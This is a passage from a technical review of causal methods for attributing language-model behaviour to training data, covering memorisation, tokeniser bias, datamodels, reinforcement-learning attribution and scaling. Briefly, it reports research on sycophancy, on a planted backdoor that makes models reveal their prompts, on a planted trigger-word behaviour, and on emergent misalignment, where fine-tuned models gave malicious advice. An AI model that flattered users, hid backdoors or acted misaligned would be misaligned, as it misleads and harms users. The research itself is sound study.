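*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this approach to measure memorisation, which it defines as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. The outcome is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. It is negative and rises towards zero as the model predicts the text better.

Suppose training used a batch of texts at step g. Let Y_c(g) be the batch's average log-likelihood at checkpoint c, and Y_c(∞) the average for held-out texts, which training never used. The simplest estimate of memorisation is Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞). It is valid if the two groups of texts would be equally easy to predict had the model trained on neither. That is uncertain for Pythia, because its developers removed near-duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data.

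Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. If g − 1 is the last checkpoint before training reached the batch, the estimator is

[Y_c(g) − Y_(g−1)(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_(g−1)(∞)].

The table gives an invented example.

| Average log-likelihood | Before the batch | Just after the batch | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −2,500 | −2,440 | −2,400 |
| Held-out texts | −2,600 | −2,580 | −2,510 |
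| Estimated effect of training on the batch | | 40 | 10 |

Just after training on the batch, its texts have gained 60 and the held-out texts 20, so the estimate is 40. Comparing their levels at that point instead of their gains would give 140, but 100 of that gap existed before training reached the batch. By the last checkpoint, the batch has gained 100 in total and the held-out texts 90, so the effect has shrunk to 10. The model predicts the batch better than at any earlier checkpoint, but mostly because it has improved at predicting text in general.

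The estimate depends on two assumptions, parallel trends and no anticipation. Parallel trends means that, without training on the batch, its average would have changed by as much as the held-out average did. If the batch average would have gained only 10 in the first period instead of 20, the true effect is 50, not 40. An analyst can't observe this untrained change, but can check whether the two averages moved together at earlier checkpoints. No anticipation means that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. This is nearly guaranteed in a single pass through the data, but it would fail for texts that the model had already trained on in an earlier pass.

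The result is a single-run effect averaged over the texts in a batch, so it does not give the effect of any one text.

### Memorisation in Pythia

The study covered six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the analysis treated all the texts used in training between two checkpoints as one group. The study sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and measured them at 96 checkpoints, up to the end of the first pass through the data. A server with a single A100 processor was enough, because the analysis only ran existing models on existing texts.

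Larger models memorised more and forgot more slowly, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect of training on a group of texts rose and fell with the learning rate, so it was stronger early in training than late. After the model trained on a group, the effect faded for about 25,000 steps and then levelled off. At the end of the first pass, many groups had no detectable effect left, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent groups.

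One explanation in the study is that a high learning rate makes the model learn more from each batch but also overwrite more of what it learned before. This is plausible, but every Pythia model used the same kind of learning-rate schedule and the same data order, so comparing checkpoints cannot fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the stage of training. The choice of measurement also matters, since the 410-million-parameter model showed immediate effects in the log-likelihood that mostly did not appear in the share of correctly predicted tokens.

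*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding about recency with an experiment. The team inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. An analyst can therefore compare the inserted texts with those left out, without assuming parallel trends. Randomisation also makes it possible to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it occurred many times, which is often hard to tell from observational data.

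Six more models received the inserted texts at different stages of training, and they could forget texts that appeared only early. Texts repeated the same number of times were also memorized less in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. *Hubble* therefore recommends placing sensitive data early in training and diluting it with more text.

### Why the method fails for sycophancy

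Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Like the rate of flattery discussed earlier, the rate of sycophancy is a single number for the whole model at each checkpoint, so there is no equivalent of the held-out texts. If that rate rises from 20% to 26% between two checkpoints, the analyst needs to know how much it would have risen without certain data. Finding out would require training a second model without that data, which is the retraining the method was meant to avoid.

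Using more test questions does not solve the problem. Flattering transcripts in the training data may affect all 1,000 prompts in a sycophancy test, which would leave no untreated control. Difference-in-differences subtracts any change the two groups share, so if the transcripts raise flattery by 6 percentage points on every prompt, the estimated effect is zero.

Spillovers of this kind can be large even between separate tests. *Train Once, Answer All* reports that training a checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Using ARC-Challenge as the control for ARC-Easy would subtract those 6.2 points from the estimated effect.

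The same work proposes a way to detect spillovers before a long run. Researchers briefly train an existing checkpoint on the data for one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the others. The work found no significant spillovers among its ten experiments, but it warns that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may interfere with one another.

An analyst might instead compare periods of training to see whether sycophancy rises more when the data contains more forum transcripts, but in a shuffled dataset the number of transcripts barely varies between periods. Each interval between Pythia's later checkpoints contains 1,024,000 sequences. If 1% of all sequences are forum transcripts, an interval has about 10,240 of them, with a standard deviation of about 100. The number therefore varies by only about 1% between intervals, while the learning rate and the model's general ability also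 change. Without shuffling, the number could vary more, but it would vary with the stage of training.

### Comparing both sides of a cutoff

Regression discontinuity is a related design for cases where a rule decides who receives a treatment. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used it in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* to study tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokeniser might treat "hello" as one token or split it into "he" and "llo". They asked how much more probability a model gives to a string of characters because the string has its own token.

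In-vocabulary strings are more common than others, so a plain comparison would be misleading. But popular tokenisers build their vocabularies by ranking candidates and keeping the first K, such as 32,000. A candidate just inside the cutoff should closely resemble one just outside it. Lesci and colleagues took a window around the cutoff and fitted

Y = a + b × rank + ψ × W,

where Y is the average log-probability of the string, and W is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if it does not. The number ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff. It equals the effect of having a token if, without the rule, the average would have passed smoothly through that point. The straight line must also describe the trend within the window well enough.

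For a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside it. This difference of 2.88 means that the same characters can be about 17 times as probable when they form one token. For a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. Estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 candidates in the window but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

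The treatment here is a vocabulary entry rather than a training example, and the estimate strictly applies only near the cutoff. However, training data often has a cutoff too, because many developers keep only documents that score above some quality threshold. If a developer released the scores and the documents just below the threshold, the same design could estimate how much training on a document improves the model's prediction of that document. Developers rarely publish such details. Even open models usually come without the list of candidates that missed the vocabulary, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models. The design also could not estimate the effect of documents on sycophancy, because documents on both sides of the threshold would share one model and therefore one rate of flattery.

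### Training many models on random subsets

A model-wide behaviour varies only between models, so estimating an effect on it requires a collection of runs with different data. For each run, the developer includes or excludes each training example by a coin toss, then trains a model and measures the behaviour. A regression across the runs estimates how much each example's inclusion changes the measurement. This avoids the confounding in the earlier example of 200 runs, because only the coin tosses affect the choice of data.

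In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach on a large scale. A datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples in its training subset. They found that a linear function often works well. It assigns each example a fixed number and adds up the numbers for the examples in the subset. The LDS tests predictions of the same form.

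The coin tosses are also independent, so runs with a given example and runs without it contain the same other data on average. The difference between the two groups' average outputs therefore estimates the effect of adding that example, however the output depends on the training data.

That effect is an average over random subsets, so it can differ from the effect of removing the example from the full dataset. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if its data includes document A or document B. The four equally likely subsets of these documents give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The average output is 1 with A and 0.5 without it, so A's effect is 0.5. But removing A from the full dataset changes nothing, because B remains.

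#### The average marginal effect

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments*, accounted for this redundancy when choosing their random subsets. In one test, an image classifier learned a wrong answer from poisoned photographs, and removing a random half of the training data did not change that answer. Removing any one photograph from the full dataset would therefore have had almost no effect. To find the photographs responsible, they needed smaller subsets, in which a single example could affect the answer.

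The average marginal effect (AME) of an example is the average change in behaviour from adding it to a random subset. Each run uses a subset built by drawing an inclusion probability p, usually from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then including each example with that probability. With the ten copies of one fact, adding a copy matters only if the other nine are absent, which has probability (1 − p)⁹. This is 0.134 when p is 0.2 but only 0.002 when p is 0.5. Averaged over the four values, each copy's AME is about 0.036. If p is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME is exactly one tenth, the same as the Shapley value.

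Varying p introduces a confounder. Runs with a high p are more likely to include each example, so the inclusion of one example becomes correlated with the inclusion of all the others. To correct for this, Lin and colleagues code an included example as 1/p and an excluded one as −1/(1 − p) in the regression. With p = 0.2, these values are 5 and −1.25, which average to zero because exclusion is four times as likely. The correlation disappears because the average is zero at every p. Lin and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, the regression coefficients then equal the AMEs up to a known constant.

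An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are examples. LASSO, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, can work with far fewer if most examples have no effect. If k of the N examples matter, the required number of runs grows in proportion to k log N. For 50 important examples among 50,000, k log N is about 540. The method needs fewer runs only because it assumes that few examples matter, which is reasonable for a small set of poisoned photographs but would be wrong if sycophancy came from slight effects of millions of ordinary conversations.

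#### What the runs cost and how often they are useful

Even 540 runs would be far too many for a large language model, costing about $1.5 billion at the $2.75 million spent on one Olmo 3 run. The number of runs actually required also includes a constant that could make it higher. Ilyas and colleagues released predictions from four million trained networks, which is feasible only when each network is small. Developers can reduce the number of runs by randomising whole sources, such as websites, instead of single documents. Lin and colleagues extend their method to nested sources, so an analyst can find an important website and then look for the important pages on it.

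Randomising all the examples at once is still much more efficient than testing them one at a time. As calculated earlier, measuring an effect one tenth as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 1,600 runs. If each example is randomly included in half of the runs, the same 1,600 can measure every example's effect at about that precision, although the standard deviation will be somewhat larger because the other data varies too. Testing thousands of examples will also produce some false alarms, which Lin and colleagues control with an additional statistical procedure.

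The runs can also be used to study behaviours that were not known when the models were trained. Lin and colleagues train the models in an offline phase and answer questions about them in an online phase. When someone notices a new behaviour, the analyst measures it in the stored models and repeats the regression, with no further training. However, the developer must still train the models beforehand, and the estimates are average effects rather than effects on a single run.

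#### Learning from the order of the data

Datamodels ignore the order in which training used the examples. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, instead used logged runs to build a simulator that predicts the loss on a test question after every step. With one example per step, its rule is

L_t = A_i × L_(t−1) + B_i,

where L_t is the loss after step t and example i is the one used at that step. The regression estimates A_i and B_i from past runs. If two redundant examples each have A = 0.5 and B = 0, the first reduces a loss of 100 to 50 and the second reduces it to 25. The second example removes less because it came second, which a method with a fixed score for each example cannot represent.

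For each setting, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model 32 times on random subsets in random orders. They fitted the simulator to 20 of the runs, used two to adjust it and tested it on the remaining ten. The rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 across settings. This correlation compares test questions within a run, so a simulator could score well by learning which questions are always hard, even if it predicted the effects of data changes poorly. The method needs no gradients and could track any measurement, such as the rate of sycophancy, but it also needs repeated runs. Guu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for pre-training, where one run can take months.

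### From small models to large ones

Developers often test data changes on small models to avoid large training runs, assuming that large models will respond in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption by training language models of different sizes on each of ten datasets, including scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and several selections of web text. They measured how well the losses of small models predicted those of a model with 760 million parameters. The table gives R² for a small model with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the large one. R² is the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a linear function of the small model's loss accounts for.

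| Test data | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 |

Predictions from a 40-million-parameter model, which used 370 times less compute than the large model, were poor for both SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models could be informative about a task without being good at it. On HellaSwag, their answers were no better than guessing, but their losses still closely followed the large model's.

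These datasets differ greatly. Results from a small model that rank Wikipedia and scientific papers correctly may still mispredict the effect of removing 1% of the documents from either. A high R² also doesn't mean the effects are the same size at both scales. To convert a small model's result into a prediction for the large one, the developer needs the slope of the line, which takes at least a few large runs to estimate.

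Evidence on single training examples comes from image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues computed attribution scores on small networks and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network was 1,000 times smaller than the large one. However, even the large network's own scores were not very accurate, so there was little accuracy to lose.

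#### How a learning rate can reverse the ranking

Transfer can fail because of a setting unrelated to the data, such as the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web dataset with a version with more duplicates removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better on the original at one ordinary learning rate, but better on the version with fewer duplicates at a slightly higher rate.

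One training step shows how this can happen. For a small learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately

−η × (gradient agreement) + η² × (curvature term).

The first term is large when the training data and the test data pull the parameters in the same direction. The better dataset can depend on the learning rate η. Suppose dataset A changes the loss by −3η + 4η² and dataset B by −2η + η². At η = 0.1 the changes are −0.26 and −0.19, so A is better. At η = 0.5 they are −0.50 and −0.75, so B is better.

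Wang and colleagues trained small models on 23 datasets and compared the resulting ranking of the datasets with rankings from larger models of up to 1 billion parameters. They tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, as a company would before an important run. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. They recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which make the curvature term negligible. The evaluation took more than 20,000 training runs, but a developer who follows the advice needs only one small run per dataset.

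They aim to find which dataset would be best after the developer has adjusted training to suit it. This estimand differs from f(w) − f(1), which keeps the learning rate and everything else about training fixed, and it does not explain the behaviour of an existing model.

#### Behaviours that appear only in larger models

The effect may also not appear in a small model. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated its experiments on models of four sizes. Adding mathematical reasoning problems to the data improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters, so a test on the 179-million-parameter model would have suggested that the problems were useless. But a planted backdoor that made models reveal their prompts worked even at the smallest size. The effects generally grew with model size.

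Memorisation in Pythia follows a similar pattern. The 410-million-parameter model predicted well which groups of texts the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise and for how long, but the two smallest models predicted this less reliably. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* suggests that this may be specific to those two models, whose training was unstable. All of these comparisons concern losses, benchmark accuracy, memorisation or planted behaviours, and it is still unclear whether a small model can predict how a data change would affect sycophancy in a large one.

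## When the model generates its own training data

All the methods so far treat the later training data as fixed. This holds in pre-training, where a model still trains on all the other documents if a developer removes one. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so removing one answer changes the model and the answers it generates in later rounds. The log of the original run doesn't contain these new answers.

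The warning that old logs can mislead in this way goes back to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), in which Bottou, Peters and colleagues studied the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A model predicts which advertisements people will click, its predictions help determine which ones people see, and their clicks become training data for later models. Testing a new model on old clicks misses this loop. Analysts usually get around the problem by assuming that one page of results doesn't affect later ones. Bottou and colleagues call this an isolation assumption and say that it is true only up to a point, so they recommend also measuring quantities that would show when it fails, such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are.

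### Two effects of the same removal

In this setting, "the effect of removing an observation" can mean two things. Fixed-log replay reruns the learner without that observation but keeps the later data that the original learner recorded, while recollection lets the changed learner gather new later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* compares the two in a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards.

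The learner chooses option A with probability p and option B with probability 1 − p. A always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. After a reward of 1 from A, the learner adds η/p to its log-odds of choosing A, log(p/(1 − p)), where η is the learning rate. After a reward of 1 from B, it subtracts η/(1 − p), and after a reward of 0 it leaves the log-odds unchanged. Dividing by the probability of the choice gives more weight to rare choices, which makes up for how seldom the learner sees their rewards.

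Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.25, chooses A in the first round and gets a reward. A learning rate of 0.275 moves p to 0.5. The second round uses a learning rate of 1.5, and the measured behaviour is p after that round. If the first observation instead has a data weight of 0, the changed learner still chooses A but learns nothing from it, so it enters the second round at p = 0.25.

| Second round | Probability, original learner | Probability, changed learner | Final p, original learner | Final p, changed learner |
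|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| B, reward | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| B, no reward | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The original learner's final p is 0.523 on average. For replay, we average the changed learner's final p, weighted by the original learner's probabilities, which gives 0.528. For recollection, we weight by the changed learner's own probabilities, which gives 0.296. Removing the first reward therefore raises the average final p by 0.006 under replay and lowers it by 0.227 under recollection.

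Replay gives a small increase because the changed learner starts the round with a lower probability of choosing A, so a reward from A adds 6 to its log-odds instead of 3, and it ends with a higher p than the original learner. But the changed learner, at p = 0.25, chooses A only half as often as the original, at p = 0.5. Because a reward in the second round almost determines the final p, this difference in how often they choose A matters far more than the larger update, and only recollection takes it into account.

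*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that the two effects of a small change in weight can have opposite signs. In this example, raising the weight of the first observation changes the expected final p at a rate of −0.010 under replay and +0.226 under recollection. The paper's main text attributes the reversal to a zero reward that corrects the learner, which can't be right because a zero reward has no effect under the paper's update rule. The proof doesn't depend on this explanation, since it uses a rewarded choice.

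Both figures average over what might have happened in the second round. An analyst with one log can compute the replay effect only for that log. If the learner chose A in the second round, the effect of the removal is 0.993 − 0.953 = +0.040. If it chose B without a reward, the effect is −0.250. MAGIC, which follows a weight change through one logged run, estimates this kind of replay effect.

### The correction for changed data

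The difference between the two effects has a simple general form. Let c be a possible continuation, meaning everything the learner might observe after the changed round, and let F(c) be the original learner's final behaviour after c. Let Q′(c) be the rate at which the probability of c changes as the weight changes. For a small change in weight,

effect under recollection = expected effect under replay + Σ Q′(c) F(c), summed over all continuations c.

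In the bandit, the correction is 0.236, and −0.010 + 0.236 = 0.226. The correction is zero when the learner doesn't influence its later data, as in pre-training on a fixed dataset. It is also zero when every continuation leads to the same final behaviour.

A more detailed log would not generally supply the correction. Suppose an analyst knew the probability of every continuation in the original run and how the learner would end up after each one at every possible weight. Replay could reveal nothing more, yet *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that this information does not identify the effect when the data is collected again.

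The proof constructs environments that look the same in all of these records but react differently to a changed learner:

1. After the first round, the learner's state is w − 1, where w is the weight of the first observation. In the original run, w = 1 and the state is 0.
2. The environment then produces a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ × state)) and otherwise a 0. The number γ describes how the environment reacts to the learner.
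3. The final behaviour equals the number that the environment produced.

In the original run, the probability of a 1 is one half for every γ. Replay also gives the same result for every γ, because the learner ends at whichever value it receives, 1 or 0. But removing the first observation sets the state to −1. The expected behaviour then falls from 0.5 to 0.12 if γ = 2, and rises to 0.88 if γ = −2. Even logs of a million original runs would not be enough to distinguish these environments, because the learner's state was 0 in every run when it interacted with the environment.

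### Reweighting the log

Logged data can identify the effect if the learner influences the future only through its actions, and the analyst knows the probability of each action. Suppose that in each round the learner receives a context x, takes an action a and gets a reward. The context and reward may depend on anything recorded earlier, including the learner's past actions, but not directly on its parameters. Each logged continuation then gets the weight

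Λ = Π π(a_s | x_s; θ′_s) / π(a_s | x_s; θ_s), multiplied over all rounds s after the changed one.

Here π is the probability of the recorded action, θ_s is the original learner's state at round s, and θ′_s is the changed learner's state after replay on the same log up to that round. The probabilities of contexts and rewards cancel because they are the same for both learners. The expected behaviour under recollection is the average of Λ × F′ over original runs that share the same history up to the changed round, where F′ is the changed learner's final behaviour after replay.

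In the bandit, a logged choice of A gets the weight 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and a choice of B gets 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The average is then

0.50 × 0.5 × 0.993 + 0.45 × 1.5 × 0.043 + 0.05 × 1.5 × 0.250 = 0.296,

which is the answer for recollection, even though it uses only the original learner's data.

The formula also requires overlap, meaning that anything the changed learner might do must have had some chance of happening in the original run. If the original learner never chose B, its log contains no results from B to reweight.

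An identification result assumes the analyst knows the full distribution of original runs, but a developer usually has only one run. One bandit log supplies a single term of the average, which is 0.496 if the learner chose A, about 0.065 if it chose B and got a reward, or 0.375 if it chose B and got none. None of these is close to the average itself, 0.296. Computing each term also requires replaying the changed learner through the rest of the log. Reweighting therefore avoids generating new data, but it still requires training on the old data.

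Bottou and colleagues used reweighting for advertising too, and preferred such simple methods to the do-calculus. They point out that its formulas often combine estimated probabilities in ways that amplify errors, especially when the change leads to situations that were rare in the log.

If contexts or rewards depend on the learner's state in an unknown way, the data no longer identify the effect, even when the analyst knows every action probability. The same environments prove this if we treat the number produced in the second round as a reward or context that depends on the learner through the unknown γ.

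### When replay is close enough

With a small learning rate, one observation barely changes the learner, and the changed learner barely changes its data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves for the two-option bandit that the gap between the two effects is then of order η². If p always stays between c and 1 − c, the learning rate is constant and no larger than c/(1 − c), and K rounds remain, the gap is at most

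S K² η² / (16c³),

where S is the steepest slope of the measured behaviour as a function of p. The example with opposite signs falls outside these conditions. It includes p = 0.25, so the learning rate could be at most one third, and its second round used 1.5.

Halving the learning rate divides this bound by four, but doubling the number of remaining rounds multiplies it by four. A developer who halves the learning rate and trains twice as long to compensate therefore ends up with the same bound. A small learning rate justifies replay over a few rounds much better than over a long run.

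As a compromise between replay and recollection, the analyst can let the changed learner influence the data for the next few rounds, then draw data as the original learner would have. The error comes only from omitting the changed learner's influence on later rounds. Attribution methods that look only a short way ahead can be interpreted this way, but the analyst still has to show that the omitted influence is small.

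### Applying the conditions to language models

These theorems have not been tested on language models, so their implications there are inferred. When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the context, the answer is the action, and the model supplies the probability of each answer. Training with fixed prompts and a fixed reward function fits the favourable case. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used such a setup to make the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model write less toxic text. The prompts came from an existing dataset, and a classifier that did not change during training supplied the reward.

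Overlap depends on how the model samples its answers. Liu and colleagues let the model choose any token at every step, but many systems exclude unlikely tokens by setting their probability to zero. A changed model might choose some of those tokens, and no reweighting of the original log could show what would have followed.

Even with overlap, the weights for long outputs would vary widely, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two models typically differ by about 10% on each token. If the tokens are also roughly independent, the log-weight of a 500-token answer has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2. A few answers would then dominate the average, and 1,000 logged answers would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 7 unweighted answers.

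Reweighting a whole run is much harder. The toxicity experiment had 300 rounds of 64 answers, each 30 tokens long. After a change in the first round, the weight would be a product over about 575,000 tokens. To keep the standard deviation of its logarithm at 1, the two models could differ by only about 0.13% per token. Reweighting might therefore work for a minor change over a few rounds, but probably not for a large removal early in a long run.

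Some other training setups don't fit the conditions. A curriculum that chooses harder prompts as the model improves still fits if it applies a fixed rule to logged scores, because contexts may depend on the recorded history. If it relies on unrecorded tests of the current model, it doesn't fit, because the dependence is unknown. A human judge who reacts only to the text of each answer fits too, but one who grows more lenient after trying out the latest model does not. When a setup doesn't fit, the developer can't tell from the log which prompts or rewards a changed model would have received, and would have to run the training again with the curriculum or judge in place.

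### Attribution within one round

One way to avoid the problem is to attribute each round of training separately. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Snapshot of Influence* for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round, PPO collects a batch of data with the current model and then trains on it for several steps. The data cannot change within a round, so replay and recollection are the same.

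Hu and colleagues scored each record with a version of TracIn, using a behaviour surrogate for total reward. In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, many of the most harmful records had a wrong estimate of whether the action was better or worse than average, so training on them reinforced bad moves or discouraged good ones. They then removed the records with negative scores and trained again from the start of the same round, which improved performance.

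They then filtered the data in every round and used the improved model to collect the next batch. Across six games and control tasks, filtering matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Removing records at random did worse than ordinary training, so the benefit did not come from using less data. In a test of making GPT-Neo less toxic, filtering removed about half of the answers in each round and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

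These comparisons include the effects of changed data, because each filtered model generated its own later batches. They show that filtering by score is a good way to train, but not that a record's score predicts how removing that record would change the final model. Hu and colleagues accept that their method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

### Measuring the correction

Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the scores across rounds. They used unrolled differentiation and added a term for the effect of a weight change on later data. This term uses the derivative of the log-probability of each recorded action, so it is a derivative version of the weight Λ. They computed scores with and without the term, then checked the predictions by removing data and retraining with newly collected data.

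| Task | Test | TracIn | Without the data term | With the data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a simulated walking robot) | LDS | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) | LDS | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| FrozenLake | Correlation for single removals | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.687 |

For the two robots, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times for each, and the data term made no difference. As we would expect from the small-learning-rate result, the term seemed to help in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher. But the standard errors of the two lower FrozenLake correlations were about 0.16, so the improvement is uncertain.

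All of these tests covered only two rounds of training, which gives a change in the data little time to build up. Liu and colleagues also left out the data term when they used the scores to filter answers in the toxicity experiment. The filtering made training more than three times as fast, but this doesn't show how large the correction from the data term would be in a language model, which nobody seems to have measured. Liu and colleagues say that the data term need not always be small.

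### BehaviorTrace

Before estimating the size of an effect, an analyst may want to know which of the model's own answers caused it to learn a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient scores can identify those answers, and released the test as a tool called BehaviorTrace. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and rewards each relative to the others.

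Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a model. The model first trained on ten examples that linked the invented word "frobnitz" to the invented word "QZXBT". It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, and during the first 200, answers containing "QZXBT" had a 50% chance of earning a large bonus. By the end, the model responded to "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" in 100%, 40% or 70% of test prompts, depending on the random seed.

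In an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus lasted throughout training, Nautiyal removed the boosted answers and retrained. The behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. The boosted answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour in that setup, though each rate was measured on only 20 test prompts.

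The next test was whether attribution could find the boosted answers. Each method selected as many answers as had been boosted, and the table gives the share of its selections that were correct. Gradient similarity compares an answer's gradient with a gradient for producing "QZXBT". Gradient size ignores the behaviour and picks the answers with the largest gradients.

| Selection | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
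|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, all steps | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size, all steps | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance, all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Gradient similarity, early steps with an update | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Chance, early steps with an update | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Gradient similarity did more than four times as well as chance over the whole run, but so did gradient size. In GRPO, a group provides no training signal if all its answers earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with boosted answers tended to have larger gradients. Among early steps that did update the model, gradient similarity was no better than chance. It could hardly have done better, because the test stored only one gradient per step, so all sixteen answers in a step shared the same score.

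Nautiyal therefore also computed a gradient for each answer, using new answers from a checkpoint at step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual. For one seed, ranking answers by their probability under the model gave an AUC of 0.724 for detecting the word, compared with 0.669 for gradient similarity. After Nautiyal adjusted for this probability, gradient similarity scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, where guessing gives 0.5. On a fresh set of answers from the second seed's model, the score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is too close to guessing to count as a success, although the first set alone would have suggested that the method worked.

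The experiment has several limits, most of which Nautiyal states. It covers one model family, one algorithm and one invented word. The per-answer test covered only one method, and it used new answers because the logs did not include the text of the original ones. A search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the boosted answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful attribution is for behaviours without such an obvious sign.

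For all three seeds, however, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295) with a target built from real answers containing the word. When Nautiyal instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Scoring short stretches of text may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, but it is unclear whether this would help with sycophancy, which can be spread across an entire response.

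## Attribution studies of misalignment, refusal and related behaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data makes it behave harmfully on unrelated topics too. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans.

Attribution researchers often study this behaviour because the harmful dataset is small and fine-tuning on a changed version takes little compute, so they can check their scores by retraining. This is rarely possible for pre-training.

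### Removing bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some harmful examples contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and they counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before fine-tuning.

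The behaviour surrogate is a weighted sum of the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. Each answer's weight is its rating minus the average rating for its question, so if a question has two answers rated 2 and 8, their weights are −3 and +3. The sum reflects what separates bad answers from good ones, while features common to both, such as being advice in English, mostly cancel out. Scoring the training examples with this gradient and EK-FAC worked only slightly better than using plain gradient similarity.

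To test the scores, they removed 20% of the examples and fine-tuned again, using 12 combinations of starting weights and data order for each removal. For comparison, they removed random examples and examples chosen by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
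| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% by WildGuard | About 47% |

The examples therefore contribute unequally. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant barely changed the result, so the shorter training did not cause it.

The harmful examples are also highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, which explains why removing the most influential fifth had only a modest effect. Differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth. The tenths in between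 mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores are informative across the whole dataset, not only at its extremes.

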